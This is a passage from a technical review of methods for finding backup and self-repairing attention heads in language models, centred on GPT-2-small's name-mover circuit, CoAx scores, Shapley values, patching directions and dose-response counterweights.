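The last term is what remains of the joint effect after subtracting all the single effects and pairwise interactions. Two invented networks show why it matters. In the first, the signal stays at 1 as long as any of s, t and u is present. In the second, s and t each supply 1, and u supplies 1 whenever at least one of them is missing.

| Term | Any one unit is enough | Backup replaces one missing primary |
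|---|---|---|
| I(s, u) | 0 | 1 |
| I(t, u) | 0 | 1 |
| I(s, t, u) | 1 | −1 |
| Change in u's effect | 1 | 1 |

Adding only the pairwise terms gives 0 for the left-hand network, which misses the backup, and 2 for the right-hand network, which counts it twice. Ablating s and t together and then u gives the correct total for both networks.

Gong and colleagues prove that this holds exactly for a primary set of any size. For the three name-movers, the change in a candidate's effect is the sum of seven interactions: three that involve one name-mover, three that involve two, and one that involves all three. CoAx measures only the sum, so it can't identify which name-mover a backup replaces, and opposing interactions can cancel.

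The score then compares the sizes of effects, which loses some information about their direction. If a head lowers a logit by 1 before the removal and raises it by 1 afterwards, the effect changes by 2 but its size stays the same, so the head scores zero. A head that still opposes the answer, but less strongly than before, gets a negative score. CoAx is therefore poorly suited to finding the negative name-movers' share of the self-repair.

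A head's effect can also grow for reasons other than repair. Removing the name-movers changes the factor by which layer normalisation rescales the residual stream, which could enlarge the effect of a head that does nothing different. Gong and colleagues tested this by holding the factor at its value in the intact model. The labelled backups kept 81% of their growth, while the other heads' average growth fell from about zero to a negative value. Rescaling therefore accounts for only a small part of the backups' growth, and holding the factor fixed separates the backups from the other heads more clearly.

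### Ablating pairs

A researcher could instead ablate each candidate together with one name-mover at a time and add up the interactions. For GPT-2-small, this takes 567 forward passes, twice as many as CoAx, and leaves out every interaction among three or more heads. It ranks the labelled backups almost as well, with an AUC of 0.93 compared with 0.94, which is a difference of about 15 of the 1,064 pairs. Including higher-order interactions is therefore a stronger reason to use CoAx in theory than on this circuit, where its clearer advantage is that it needs half as many forward passes.

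Pairwise ablation can also be used without a primary set, by scanning all possible pairs. GPT-2-small has 10,296 pairs of heads. At the speed Gong and colleagues measured for single ablations, testing them all would take about three and a half minutes, and testing the 523,776 pairs in Llama-3.1-8B would take about 26 hours. The first version of their paper used pairwise interactions to judge which heads belong to the same group. For the name-mover group, the AUC was 0.76 with the interactions and 0.34 without them.

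Such a scan would show which heads compensate for each other, but not which of them is the backup, because I(s, u) equals I(u, s). A researcher could identify the backup by comparing the heads' direct effects in the intact model. The scan would also miss any group of three heads in which one surviving head is enough to preserve the behavior.

### Averaging over many removals

Another way to avoid choosing a primary set is to remove many different combinations of units and average the results, as the Shapley value does. The economist Lloyd Shapley introduced it in the 1950s to divide a group's reward among its members. When units are added to an empty network one at a time, a unit's Shapley value is the average improvement in performance when it is added, over all possible orders.

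Suppose a network succeeds if either of two units is present. Whichever unit is added first raises performance from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing, so averaging over both orders gives each a Shapley value of 0.5. Ablating either unit alone doesn't change performance, so both get an ablation score of 0. An inert unit has a Shapley value of 0 because it never adds anything. Shapley values therefore distinguish the backup from an inert unit in this example, without anyone having to specify what might fail.

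*Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks* (Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues, 2004) brought this idea to lesion studies. The following year, Kaufman and colleagues applied it to published experiments in which researchers had destroyed neurons in the worm *C. elegans* with a laser. The analysis covered eight pairs of neurons, which allow 256 combinations, but data existed for only 31. The group trained a statistical model on those 31 to predict the rest, and it explained between 65% and 80% of the variation in held-out experiments.

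They also computed something close to a removed-state score: the Shapley value of one element in a system from which another element is missing. Their measure of interaction takes the joint value of two elements and subtracts the value that each has when the other is missing. For two units that can fully replace each other, this is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, so redundancy gives a negative number. (In the formula for I(s, u), the same redundancy comes out positive, because D measures damage instead of performance.)

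A unit's contribution can grow after another unit is removed either because it is a backup or because it has an opposing function that the removed unit was suppressing. A score based on growth alone does not distinguish these cases. In the worm data, two pairs of neurons, ASE and ASH, had a negative interaction for three of the four chemicals tested, meaning that each contributed more when the other was gone. ASE helps the worm move towards attractive chemicals, while ASH works against this and has a known role in avoiding toxic ones, so they are not substitutes. Instead, each seems to suppress the other.

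Researchers can run as many ablations on an artificial network as their computing power allows, but exact Shapley values still require too many. GPT-2-small's 144 heads, for example, form about 2 × 10⁴³ possible sets. In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) estimated the values by sampling random orders of units. For an image network with 2,976 filters (its units), plain sampling needed roughly 100,000 samples. They reduced this to fewer than 10,000 for most filters by concentrating on those whose place among the top 100 was still uncertain. Even 10,000 full orders of GPT-2-small's heads would take 1.44 million forward passes, about 5,000 times as many as CoAx needs.

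The values identify units that matter. In Inception-v3, an image classifier with 17,216 filters, removing the ten filters with the highest values cut accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing twenty cut it to 8%. Removing twenty random filters made no difference. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) extends the method from a single measure of performance to a network's whole output, such as every pixel of a generated image.

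A high Shapley value indicates that a unit matters, but it does not distinguish a primary from its backup, or either from an ordinary unit. In the example with two interchangeable units, the primary and its backup would each have a value of 0.5, as would an ordinary unit that always contributes 0.5.

Shapley values can also make backups look minor when they depend on earlier units. Suppose a network needs all of ten earlier units, plus either a primary or its backup. The backup improves performance only when it is added second to last, after all ten earlier units and before the primary. This happens in 1 of every 132 orders, giving the backup a value of 0.008. Each of the earlier units has a value of 0.098, about 13 times as high. The backup still ranks above an inert unit in principle, but distinguishing 0.008 from zero takes many samples. The IOI circuit has this kind of structure, because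 the name-movers and their backups rely on earlier heads to detect the repeated name. CoAx avoids the problem by removing only the primary set and leaving the earlier heads in place.

### Two directions of patching

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, trace the problem to the direction in which researchers usually intervene. The usual method, noising, runs the model on the original sentence and replaces one unit's output with its output on a corrupted sentence. Denoising instead runs the model on the corrupted sentence and restores one unit's original output.

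The direction that works depends on how a later unit combines its inputs. Chen and colleagues distinguish AND gates, which need every input, OR gates, which need only one, and ADDER gates, which sum their inputs. They built a two-head toy model of each gate. A removed head outputs 0 and an intact head outputs 1, except for one head in the ADDER gate, which outputs 1.5 when intact. The later unit applies a function to the sum x of the two outputs.

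| Gate | Function | Both heads | One head | No heads | Noising one head | Denoising one head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | max(0, x − 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | falls by 1 | no change |
| OR | 1 − max(0, 1 − x) | 1 | 1 | 0 | no change | rises by 1 |
| ADDER | max(0, x) | 2.5 | 1 or 1.5 | 0 | falls by 1 or 1.5 | rises by 1 or 1.5 |

Noising identifies both heads in the AND and ADDER gates but neither in the OR gate, because when one head is noised, the other keeps the output at 1. Gradient scores also fail on the OR gate, because small changes to either head don't affect the output when both are present. ACDC tests connections one by one and permanently discards those that seem unnecessary. In the OR gate, it discards whichever head it tests first and keeps the other, because removing both would change the output. The circuit it returns therefore depends on the order of the search.

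Denoising finds both heads in the OR gate but misses the AND gate, so Chen and colleagues run both noising and denoising and combine the results. They classify connections that only noising finds as AND, those that only denoising finds as OR, and those that both find as ADDER. If noising selects many more connections than denoising, ordinary ADDER connections are mislabelled as AND. To prevent this, Chen and colleagues require both methods to select the same number of connections.

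Chen and colleagues added this procedure to ACDC, EAP and a third discovery method, and tested it on IOI and two other tasks in GPT-2-small. Removing a combined circuit from the model damaged performance more than removing a circuit with the same number of connections found by noising alone, which suggests that the combined circuits include more of the redundant parts. The two kinds of circuit were about equally faithful on average. They acknowledge that this makes it hard to show a practical advantage and describe their contribution as mainly theoretical.

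On IOI, the OR connections into a unit nearly always came from heads that do the same job. For example, one backup name-mover received input from several of the heads that steer attention away from the repeated name. This fits the idea that OR gates join interchangeable units, although these heads sit earlier in the circuit than the name-movers and their backups.

Denoising should work well for permanent duplicates, which have a useful output in the intact model that an experimenter can restore. It is less promising for dormant backups, because it restores the output they had while the primary was working. In GPT-2-small, this output is small because the name-movers' copying reduces the backups' attention to the right name, so restoring it should add little. Removing the primary set lets the backups compute the new output that repairs the damage.

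### The need to supply the primary set

The main objection to CoAx is that it can find backup units only if the units that carry the behaviour are already known. Gong and colleagues accept this and describe the method as completing a circuit that another method has found. Their tests on the eight labelled backups show how much the results depend on the set of primary units they supply.

| Primary set supplied to CoAx | AUC for the labelled backups |
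|---|---|
| The three name-movers | 0.94 |
| Name-movers plus one head from outside the circuit | 0.92 |
| Name-movers plus four heads from outside the circuit | 0.74 |
| Heads that steer attention away from the repeated name | 0.69 |
| Other heads from the same layers | 0.54 |
| Random heads whose removal does equal damage | 0.43 |
| Induction heads, which help detect the repetition | 0.36 |

An incomplete primary set does less harm than a wrong one. In the first version of the paper, which used somewhat different settings, the AUC was 0.80 when one name-mover was supplied and 0.93 with two.

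A unit is a backup for a particular set, and there is no reason to expect a head that compensates for missing name-movers to also compensate for missing induction heads. When the induction heads are the primary set, CoAx ranks units by how much they grow after the induction heads are removed. The eight labels are then the wrong standard, so the low figures are not exactly errors. However, CoAx produces a ranking for any set, and a researcher cannot tell from the ranking alone that the set was a poor choice.

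Gong and colleagues tried to avoid relying on outside knowledge by choosing the primary set automatically. In the first version of the paper, they used the one, two or three heads with the highest AtP scores on the answer margin, which gave AUCs of 0.50, 0.60 and 0.46. Choosing the heads with the largest single-ablation effects gave lower AUCs, from 0.30 to 0.33. The best of these results, 0.60, is far below CoAx's AUC with the documented name-movers. It is also below the 0.82 that the same version reported for AtP* with GradDrop, which needs no primary set, though the revised version reports only 0.67 for AtP*.

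Self-repair causes part of this failure. It reduces the damage from ablating the name-movers, so methods that look for damaging ablations can miss them. CoAx can identify the backups only after another method has identified the primary units.

On this task, other evidence can do that. Gong and colleagues searched the intact model for heads that attend to the right name and copy names. They took the three with the largest direct effects, which were the three documented name-movers. But this search relied on knowing what a name-mover does. For a behaviour nobody has analysed, a researcher wouldn't know what the primary heads attend to or how many to look for.

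A trial with automatically chosen sets gives a better idea of that situation. The first version of the paper took the top three heads from AtP, EAP-IG and AtP* in turn and used CoAx to add four more heads to each set. Ablating these enlarged sets did far more damage than ablating the same top three with four random heads, so the added heads mattered to the task. But none of them was a labelled backup, and their outputs grew by only 2% to 5% on average when the supposed primaries were ablated, compared with 15% for the labelled backups when the real name-movers were ablated. A researcher might therefore be able to detect a wrong primary set by checking whether the selected heads' outputs grow, although this comparison comes from a single task.

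## The case that compensating units are never dormant

Measuring a head's effect with and without the primary set shows how much the effect grew, but not whether the head was inactive until the primaries failed or had responded to them all along. In the second case, its effect would have risen a little with every bit of signal they lost. Ahmad and colleagues argue that the response is always there, as a fixed property of the trained network.

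### Units that push against the answer

Earlier work on the causes of self-repair had already suggested this. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated whole attention layers of a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on factual prompts, and other layers partly compensated. They also found that the late blocks of neurons lower the logit of whichever token the model ranks highest.

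Suppose the earlier layers give a token a logit of 5, and a late block always subtracts 40% of it, leaving 3. If we ablate a layer that supplied 2 of the 5, the late block receives 3, subtracts 1.2 and leaves 1.8. The final logit falls by 1.2 instead of 2, which looks like repair, although the late block was active both times and followed the same rule.

McDougall and colleagues found a rule of this type in head 10.7 of GPT-2-small, one of the two negative name-movers. When earlier parts of the model predict a token that already occurs in the text, the head attends to that occurrence and lowers the token's logit. They call this copy suppression, and it accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect on ordinary text. On the IOI task, the head therefore lowers the logit of "Mary" less once the name-movers no longer predict that name.

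Rushing and Nanda traced part of the repair on ordinary text to small sets of neurons that counteract an earlier head's output, and do so less when that head is ablated. They call this anti-erasure. The neurons responsible differ from prompt to prompt.

Another part of the repair involves no compensating unit at all. Ablating a head usually shrinks the residual stream, so the final layer normalisation divides it by a smaller factor, S′ instead of S. If no other unit responds,

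change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect

If a logit is 15, a head's direct effect is 0.5, and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02, removing the head changes the logit by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so rescaling alone makes up more than half of the 0.5 loss. Rushing and Nanda measured the ratio for one last-layer head in Pythia-160M, using the 2% of a million tokens on which the head's direct effect was largest. The ratio exceeded 1 on 91% of those tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text, and on all of them when they replaced it with zero. They estimate that rescaling may account for 30% of the repair of direct effects.

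None of these mechanisms requires a dormant unit. Rushing and Nanda still doubted that self-repair has a single explanation, because its amount varied so much between tokens. For some heads in Pythia-410M, they saw no clear relation between a head's direct effect on a token and the loss from ablating the head. Ahmad and colleagues reply that ordinary ablation removes a different amount of signal on each prompt, so the response should vary even if every unit follows a fixed rule.

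### The dose axis

To control how much signal they remove, Ahmad and colleagues use pairs of prompts that differ only in what makes the answer right, such as a true statement and a false version of it. Let a be a primary unit's activation on one prompt, a′ its activation on the partner prompt, and m the midpoint between them. The intervention sets the activation to

m + λ × (a − a′)/2

The dose is λ. At +1, the activation is unchanged. At 0, it is midway between its original value and its partner's, and carries no information about which answer is right. At −1, it takes the partner's value and signals the wrong answer.

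Every ordinary ablation corresponds to some dose, but the experimenter rarely chooses it. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, so the midpoint is 4. Setting the activation to zero on the true statement gives a dose of −2, which does much more than reverse the signal. Doing the same on the false statement gives +2, which strengthens the signal the ablation was supposed to remove. Replacing the activation with an average of 4 gives a dose of 0 for this pair, but −3 for a true statement with an activation of 6 whose partner has 5. Substituting the activation from a random prompt of the same task is roughly equally likely to give +1, which changes nothing, or −1, which reverses the signal.

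With the primary held at a given dose, they measure what each later unit contributes. They replace that unit's activation with the value it takes on the partner prompt, where the primary receives the same dose of the partner's signal, and record how far the margin for the right answer falls. Their law is that

contribution = constant + slope × λ

The constant is what the unit contributes without any signal from the primary. A unit with a negative slope contributes more as the primary's signal weakens, and they call it a counterweight. One with a positive slope passes the signal on and weakens with it, so they call it a relay. Their fitted lines for three neurons in Mistral-7B give these contributions:

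| Neuron (layer, number) | Constant | Slope | Dose +1 (intact) | Dose 0 | Dose −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31, 8773 (counterweight) | −0.393 | −0.398 | −0.791 | −0.393 | 0.005 |
| 24, 4907 (counterweight) | 0.095 | −0.093 | 0.002 | 0.095 | 0.188 |
| 24, 5072 (relay) | 0.070 | 0.042 | 0.112 | 0.070 | 0.028 |

Neuron 8773 pushes against the right answer in the intact model and merely stops doing so as the signal reverses. Neuron 4907 matters more for the search for backups. Its constant and slope almost cancel at a dose of +1, which is the intact model, so a score that measures one unit at a time there captures only their sum, 0.002. The neuron still responds to the primary as strongly at that dose as anywhere else on the line, so a unit can look dormant without ever having been switched off.

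### How well the line holds

Ahmad and colleagues tested the law on four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama-3, Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral), which judged factual statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the effect on the verdict, and these served as the primaries. The researchers used only the weights to choose candidates, selecting units whose output makes words for truth and falsehood more or less likely. Two-thirds of the candidates downstream of a primary were single neurons, and most of the rest were parts of attention heads.

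Of those 81 candidates, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. These included 52 counterweights and 16 relays, a ratio that may reflect how the group chose its candidates. The group fitted each line at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then tested it at +0.5 and −0.5. The lines explained 65% to 91% of the variation at these new doses, depending on the model. The size of a unit's slope also correlated (0.55 to 0.82) with how closely the primary's output lines up with the weights through which the unit reads the residual stream. This suggests that the slope reflects the network's wiring and not just the way the group intervened.

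A straight line only approximates the responses in the same data. At the half doses, a slightly curved line had about a sixth of the straight line's squared error, measured relative to the noise. Beyond a dose of −1, the responses levelled off, and only ten of the 68 units stayed on their lines. Any smooth response looks straight over a short enough range, so the nearly straight responses are informative mainly because the doses ran from the intact signal to its complete reversal. A unit with a sharp threshold in that range should have stood out.

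Ahmad and colleagues also found that rescaling by the final normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the growth in the units they checked. This doesn't contradict the 30% from Rushing and Nanda, because replacing a signal with its opposite may not shrink the residual stream as deleting it does. Ahmad and colleagues say their check does not carry over to deletion. In the earlier deletion test in GPT-2-small, the labelled backups kept most of their growth with the normalisation held fixed.

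### The name-mover circuit on the dose axis

The test on GPT-2-small is directly relevant to the heads labelled as backups. Ahmad and colleagues paired each of 300 IOI sentences with a copy in which the two names were swapped, then intervened on heads 9.6 and 9.9 at a series of strengths. They did not intervene on the third name-mover, 10.0, so it could still respond. Ten of the heads they studied are in later layers, so the intervention can affect them.

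| Head | Label from Wang and colleagues | Slope | Follows the line? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | negative name-mover | −0.886 | yes |
| 11.2 | backup | −0.127 | yes |
| 10.2 | backup | −0.084 | yes |
| 11.6 | none | −0.058 | yes |
| 10.0 | name-mover | −0.055 | yes |
| 11.10 | negative name-mover | −0.035 | no, curved |
| 11.9 | backup | −0.018 | yes |
| 10.10 | backup | −0.018 | yes |
| 10.6 | backup | −0.012 | no clear slope |
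| 10.1 | backup | −0.004 | no clear slope |

All seven heads that follow the line are counterweights, but only four of them are among the eight documented backups. (Ahmad and colleagues also count 11.6 as a backup, though it is not on the original list.) Head 10.7 has the largest slope, more than three times the four backups' slopes combined. Nobody had called that head dormant, since researchers already knew that it opposes the answer in the intact model. The evidence that the backups themselves have a standing response is real but much weaker than the count of seven out of ten suggests.

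Head 11.10 turned out to support the account. It responds to the name-movers largely through 10.7, and when the group controlled 10.7 along with the two name-movers, a straight line explained 97% of the variation instead of 41%. Across the ten heads, the size of the slope also correlated (0.82) with how strongly the name-movers' output feeds into a head's queries, which help determine where it attends. There was no such correlation for keys or values. This agrees with the earlier finding that backups and negative heads respond to the name-movers by changing where they attend.

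Head 10.6 is harder to explain. Gong and colleagues use it as their example of a dormant backup because its direct effect triples after they remove all three name-movers. Yet its direct effect barely changes along the dose axis. Removing the third name-mover can't have changed 10.6's output, because the two heads are in the same layer and heads in the same layer don't receive each other's output. The difference more likely comes from the type of intervention. Trading the names leaves 9.6 and 9.9 copying a name, whereas setting them to zero stops the copying. A backup that responds to whether any name is being copied could therefore stay flat when the names are traded and grow when the heads are set to zero.

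The count of seven also depends on where each head's replacement value comes from. The table uses values from the intact model. When the values came from the dosed model, as in the true-or-false task, all ten heads had reliable slopes, but the lines predicted new doses less well.

The two remaining documented backups, 9.0 and 9.7, produce the same output whether or not the name-movers are present, because they share a layer with 9.6 and 9.9 and come before 10.0. Their measured direct effect can change only through the final normalisation, and removing them can do more damage only because later parts of the network respond differently. Among the types described at the start, they come closest to permanent duplicates, and they are neither dormant heads that become active nor counterweights that weaken.

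### Turning the name-movers down in steps

In the revised version of their paper, Gong and colleagues report a test that doesn't depend on swapping names. They scaled down the outputs of all three name-movers in quarter steps and measured the documented backups at each step. Output size is relative to the intact model, and the last column gives the average drop in the answer margin from ablating one backup.

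| Share of name-mover output removed | Answer margin | Backups' output size | Random heads' output size | Cost of removing a backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.583 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.047 |
| 25% | 2.502 | 1.038 | 1.002 | 0.062 |
| 50% | 2.441 | 1.077 | 1.003 | 0.076 |
| 75% | 2.398 | 1.114 | 1.005 | 0.090 |
| 100% | 2.357 | 1.150 | 1.006 | 0.104 |

The backups' output grows almost linearly, by 0.038, 0.039, 0.037 and 0.036 in the four steps. If the backups all switched on when half the signal had gone, their output would stay near 1.000 and then jump. The damage from removing a backup is just as close to linear. If s is the share of the name-movers' output still in place, 0.104 − 0.057 × s reproduces all five values to within 0.001. The law of Ahmad and colleagues predicts this line, because scaling an output down in equal steps also changes the dose in equal steps.

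The table also shows that the average backup is not strictly dormant. Removing one from the intact model lowers the margin by 0.047, which is 45% of the drop it causes once the name-movers have been removed. But 0.047 is less than 2% of the margin, so a single-ablation score can rank the head among many that have nothing to do with the repair.

However, a straight line is compatible with perfect dormancy. In the gate example that Gong and colleagues use for their proof, removing the backup has an effect of 1 − q, where q is the primary's strength. This is also a straight line, with a constant of 1 and a slope of −1, and it reaches exactly zero in the intact model. The backup is therefore perfectly dormant, judged by its effect, and a perfect counterweight, judged by its slope, so the two groups disagree less than their terms suggest. The data are instead evidence against a head that ignores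 the primaries until they have nearly failed.

Even that conclusion rests on averages over heads and prompts. If each head switched on abruptly, but at a different level on each prompt, the average could still rise in a nearly straight line. The lines from Ahmad and colleagues have the same weakness because they are averages over hundreds of prompt pairs. Curves for single heads on single prompts would show whether each head responds gradually or switches on abruptly. The average also includes the two layer-9 heads, whose output cannot change, so if 1.150 is a plain average over the eight backups, the other six must average 1.20.

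The backups respond less evenly when whole name-movers are removed one after another. Their output grew by 0.031 after the first removal, 0.051 after the second and 0.068 after the third, even though Gong and colleagues first removed the name-movers with the largest individual effects. One explanation is that the remaining name-movers continue to suppress the backups. Ahmad and colleagues saw something similar in Mistral, where moderate doses to both primary neurons together changed the later units by more than the sum of the changes from dosing each neuron alone. A slope therefore applies to the particular set of primaries it was measured on, and the slopes for individual primaries need not add up to the slope for the set.

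A unit that barely responded to the primary in the intact model and activated only under ablation would contradict Ahmad and colleagues' account. They accept that their results do not rule out such units.

### A kind of head or a matter of degree

If the response is always present, a researcher can in principle detect it without removing anything completely. Scaling the name-movers down by a quarter produces about a quarter of the full growth in the backups' effect and disturbs the rest of the network much less. But scores that examine one unit at a time still miss the response. The slope describes how a unit responds to a primary, so measuring it requires changing the primary or at least knowing which weights to compare. Even the weight-based estimate from Ahmad and colleagues starts from a known primary, and it cannot distinguish a counterweight from a relay.

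The slopes suggest that heads act as backups to varying degrees, whereas eight yes-or-no labels and an AUC suit a test in which backups are a distinct kind of head. Among the six documented backups that the intervention could reach, the slopes range in size from 0.004 to 0.127, a thirtyfold difference, yet the AUC treats all six the same. Head 11.6 has a steeper slope than four of them but isn't labeled a backup, so a score loses credit for ranking it highly. A test of degree would give every head a measured value, such as its slope or the amount of repair it carries, and check whether a score puts the heads in the same order.

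Such a test would still need a definition of backing up. Head 10.7 is the most important compensating head in the circuit by the size of its slope, but it is not one of the eight labeled heads, and it reduces the loss mainly by opposing the right name less. If any route to recovery counts as backing up, 10.7 should rank first.

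## Where the labels of true backups come from

Computing an AUC requires a yes-or-no label for every unit, so researchers must decide what counts as a backup before they can test a score. The labels can come from four sources, and their meaning depends on the source.

| Source of the labels | What a "yes" guarantees | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Hand analysis after removing the primaries | The head affects the answer directly once the primaries are gone | Whether scores that take a similar measurement have an unfair advantage |
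| Hand analysis of the intact model | The head can do the primaries' job but contributes little | Whether it takes over when they fail |
| Simulated units | The unit's effect grows after the removal, because the designer made it grow | Whether units in real networks behave this way |
| Networks trained around a known circuit | The unit or connection takes part in the task | Whether it is a backup |

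### Labels read off after the removal

The eight documented backups in GPT-2-small come from the first source. Wang and colleagues counted only direct effects on the answer after ablating the name-movers, so a head that helps only by enabling other heads to recover the answer does not qualify, even if much of the repair depends on it. Some of the heads that steer attention away from the repeated name also helped the answer directly after the ablation, but Wang and colleagues left them off the list because they already belonged to another group. A score that ranks one of these heads highly loses credit for it.

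Heads with large direct effects tend to be near the end of the network, and all eight labelled heads are in the last three of the twelve layers. Of the 133 unlabelled candidates, 25 are in those three layers and 108 are in earlier ones. A score based only on whether a head is in the last three layers would therefore have an AUC of (108 + 12.5)/133, or 0.91, without measuring anything about backups. Gong and colleagues checked for this by ranking only the heads in those three layers, and CoAx still reached an AUC of 0.91.

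The labelled heads also behave differently from one another. Wang and colleagues examined each one while the name-movers were still working. Heads 9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10 behave much like name-movers. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to both names and copy them. Head 11.2 attends more to "John", the wrong answer, and mostly copies it. Head 9.7 attends to the second "John", and the paper describes it in one place as copying that name and in another as writing negatively. A score designed to find weak copies of the name-movers could reasonably miss half of these heads.

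A score that repeats the labelling measurement has an advantage. Gong and colleagues tried one that removes the name-movers and ranks heads by how much their direct effect on the answer changes. Its AUC was 0.971, against 0.941 for CoAx, a difference of about 32 of the 1,064 pairs. Its AUC falls short of 1 partly because the two measurements differ. Wang and colleagues replaced the name-movers' outputs with averages and measured the size of each effect afterwards, whereas Gong and colleagues set the outputs to zero and measured how much each effect changed.

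CoAx may share some of this advantage because it removes the same three heads that Wang and colleagues removed to make the labels, although it doesn't use the right answer or direct effects. Intact-state scores are computed with those heads in place. We can't tell from the labels alone whether these scores do badly because they miss real backups or because the labels came from a different state of the model.

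### Labels rebuilt from the intact model

To separate these explanations, Gong and colleagues made a second set of labels for GPT-2-small without removing anything. They started with the family of heads that attend to the right name and copy names. The three heads in this family with the largest direct effects are the name-movers. They discarded any other head whose direct effect comes close to the weakest name-mover's, and labelled the remaining heads, which contribute little, as dormant.

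This left five heads. Three are among the documented eight, and the other two are 11.1 and 11.6. Head 11.6 is the one Ahmad and colleagues had counted as a backup because it responded steadily to the name-movers, so two quite different methods now point to it.

| Score | AUC, rebuilt labels | Average precision, rebuilt labels |
|---|---|---|
| Change in direct effect after removal | 0.985 | 0.599 |
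| CoAx | 0.983 | 0.586 |
| Co-activation with the name-movers | 0.955 | 0.312 |
| Single ablation | 0.444 | 0.036 |

Average precision gives more weight to the top of the list. For each true head, it takes the share of heads from the top down to that head that are true, then averages these shares. With five true heads among 141, a random order gives about 0.07.

The labelling measurement's lead over CoAx shrinks from 0.030 on the documented labels to 0.002 (about one pair in 680) on the rebuilt ones. We would expect this if the lead came mostly from repeating the original procedure. Single ablation still does badly on the rebuilt labels, so its failure doesn't depend on labelling heads after a removal.

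The rebuilt labels have their own bias. The rule keeps only heads with small direct effects in the intact model, which somewhat disadvantages scores based on contributions in that model, though most of the other 136 heads contribute little to the answer too. The rule would also favour a score that ranks heads by attention to the right name, since the family was chosen that way.

A head that can copy a name but contributes little isn't necessarily a backup, because it might still contribute little after the name-movers are removed. Gong and colleagues therefore compared the five heads with control heads that were in the same layers and had nearly the same effect when ablated in the intact model.

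| After removing the name-movers | Five labelled heads | Matched controls |
|---|---|---|
| Output size, relative to the intact model | 1.159 | 1.091 |
| Rise in direct effect on the answer | 0.187 | 0.047 |
| Drop in margin from ablating the head | 0.197 | −0.062 |
| Drop in margin from holding the head at its intact output | 0.514 | 0.134 |

All four measurements favour the labelled heads. The last is the most useful because it shows that the margin depends on the labelled heads being free to change their output. The controls' output also grew by 9%, so growth in output alone is a weak sign of backing up.

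The outcome could depend on how large the rule makes the family and how close to a primary a head may come before the rule discards it. Gong and colleagues varied both, which gave 20 sets of labels. CoAx scored between 0.970 and 0.992 on them, and single ablation scored between 0.394 and 0.483. The result is therefore stable under these choices, but the 20 sets add little independent evidence because they overlap heavily and describe one circuit in one model.

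### A simulation with a hundred backups

An AUC based on only five or eight true backup heads is imprecise. Gong and colleagues also simulated a case with 100 backups, without a neural network. Each simulated unit has a direction in a 192-dimensional space, which stands in for the logits, and a strength that sets how far the unit pushes in that direction. One direction in the space represents the right answer.

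| Type of unit | Number | Direction | Strength, primaries present | Strength, primaries removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary | 4 | partly towards the answer | about 0.9 | removed |
| Backup | 100 | close to that of one primary | about 0.04 | about 0.42, varying between units |
| Inert | 100 | random | about 0.13 | about 0.13 |

The measured effect of ablating a unit is its strength times its direction, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 in every dimension. Each score is tested on how well it ranks the backups above the inert units. Over 40 repetitions, CoAx had an average AUC of 0.90. A score that measures how far a unit pushes towards the answer after the primaries are removed, as a gradient would, averaged 0.85. The same score averaged 0.51 with the primaries present, and the energy of the intact effect (its squared length) averaged 0.42.

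The AUC of 0.42 is below the 0.5 expected from a score with no information about the backups because of the strength assigned to the inert units. That strength adds 0.13², or 0.0169, to an inert unit's energy, while a backup's strength adds 0.04², or 0.0016, so the inert unit has 0.0153 more energy on average. Noise adds about 192 × 0.05² = 0.48 to both, with a standard deviation of about 0.05 across units and about 0.07 for the difference between two units. The average gap is therefore 0.22 standard deviations, and the backup has more energy than the inert unit in about 41% of pairs.

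The same calculation reproduces the results that Gong and colleagues reported for other amounts of noise.

| Noise per dimension | Intact energy, calculated AUC | Intact energy, reported AUC | CoAx, reported AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.90 |
| 0.08 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.82 |
| 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| 0.16 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.63 |

With less noise, the intact score gets worse, because it measures the inert units' larger strength more accurately. At the lowest noise level, reversing the ranking would identify the backups with an AUC of 0.70. So the intact state of this simulation contains information about which units are backups, but the score ranks them in the wrong order. The proof by Gong and colleagues doesn't predict this result. It describes a backup and an inert unit that look identical in the intact model, which gives a tie and an AUC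 of 0.5. In their first version, Gong and colleagues said incorrectly that the results were exactly what the proof predicts.

The heads in GPT-2-small differ in the opposite direction. Ablating a documented backup in the intact model does a little more damage, on average, than ablating a random head. Ranking the heads by intact energy picks out the documented backups with an AUC of 0.60, slightly better than chance. The simulated backups are also much more dormant than the real ones. Their strength in the intact state is about a tenth of their strength after the removal, while the real heads' effect on the margin in the intact state is nearly half of what it is after the removal.

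The simulation tests only which calculations detect growth in a unit's effect when noise hides that effect at first. It supports the claims that more data from the intact state would not help much in finding nearly dormant units at realistic noise levels, and that comparing two states can find them. It cannot show how common such units are.

Its design also partly determines the result. Every backup's effect grows after the removal and no inert unit's does, so growth separates the two groups by construction. No unit has a large effect both before and after the removal, so there is little reason to subtract the intact effect. A score that used only the energy after the removal would probably do about as well as CoAx here. In GPT-2-small, that score had an AUC of 0.76 and CoAx had 0.94, because some heads there matter a great deal with or without the name-movers.

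### Backups that write away from the answer

Gong and colleagues used the same simulation to test whether it matters what a backup writes. They varied the share of each backup's energy that lies along the answer direction and kept its total energy fixed.

| Share of energy along the answer | CoAx | Answer-direction score, primaries removed | Answer-direction score, primaries present |
|---|---|---|---|
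| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.49 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.48 |

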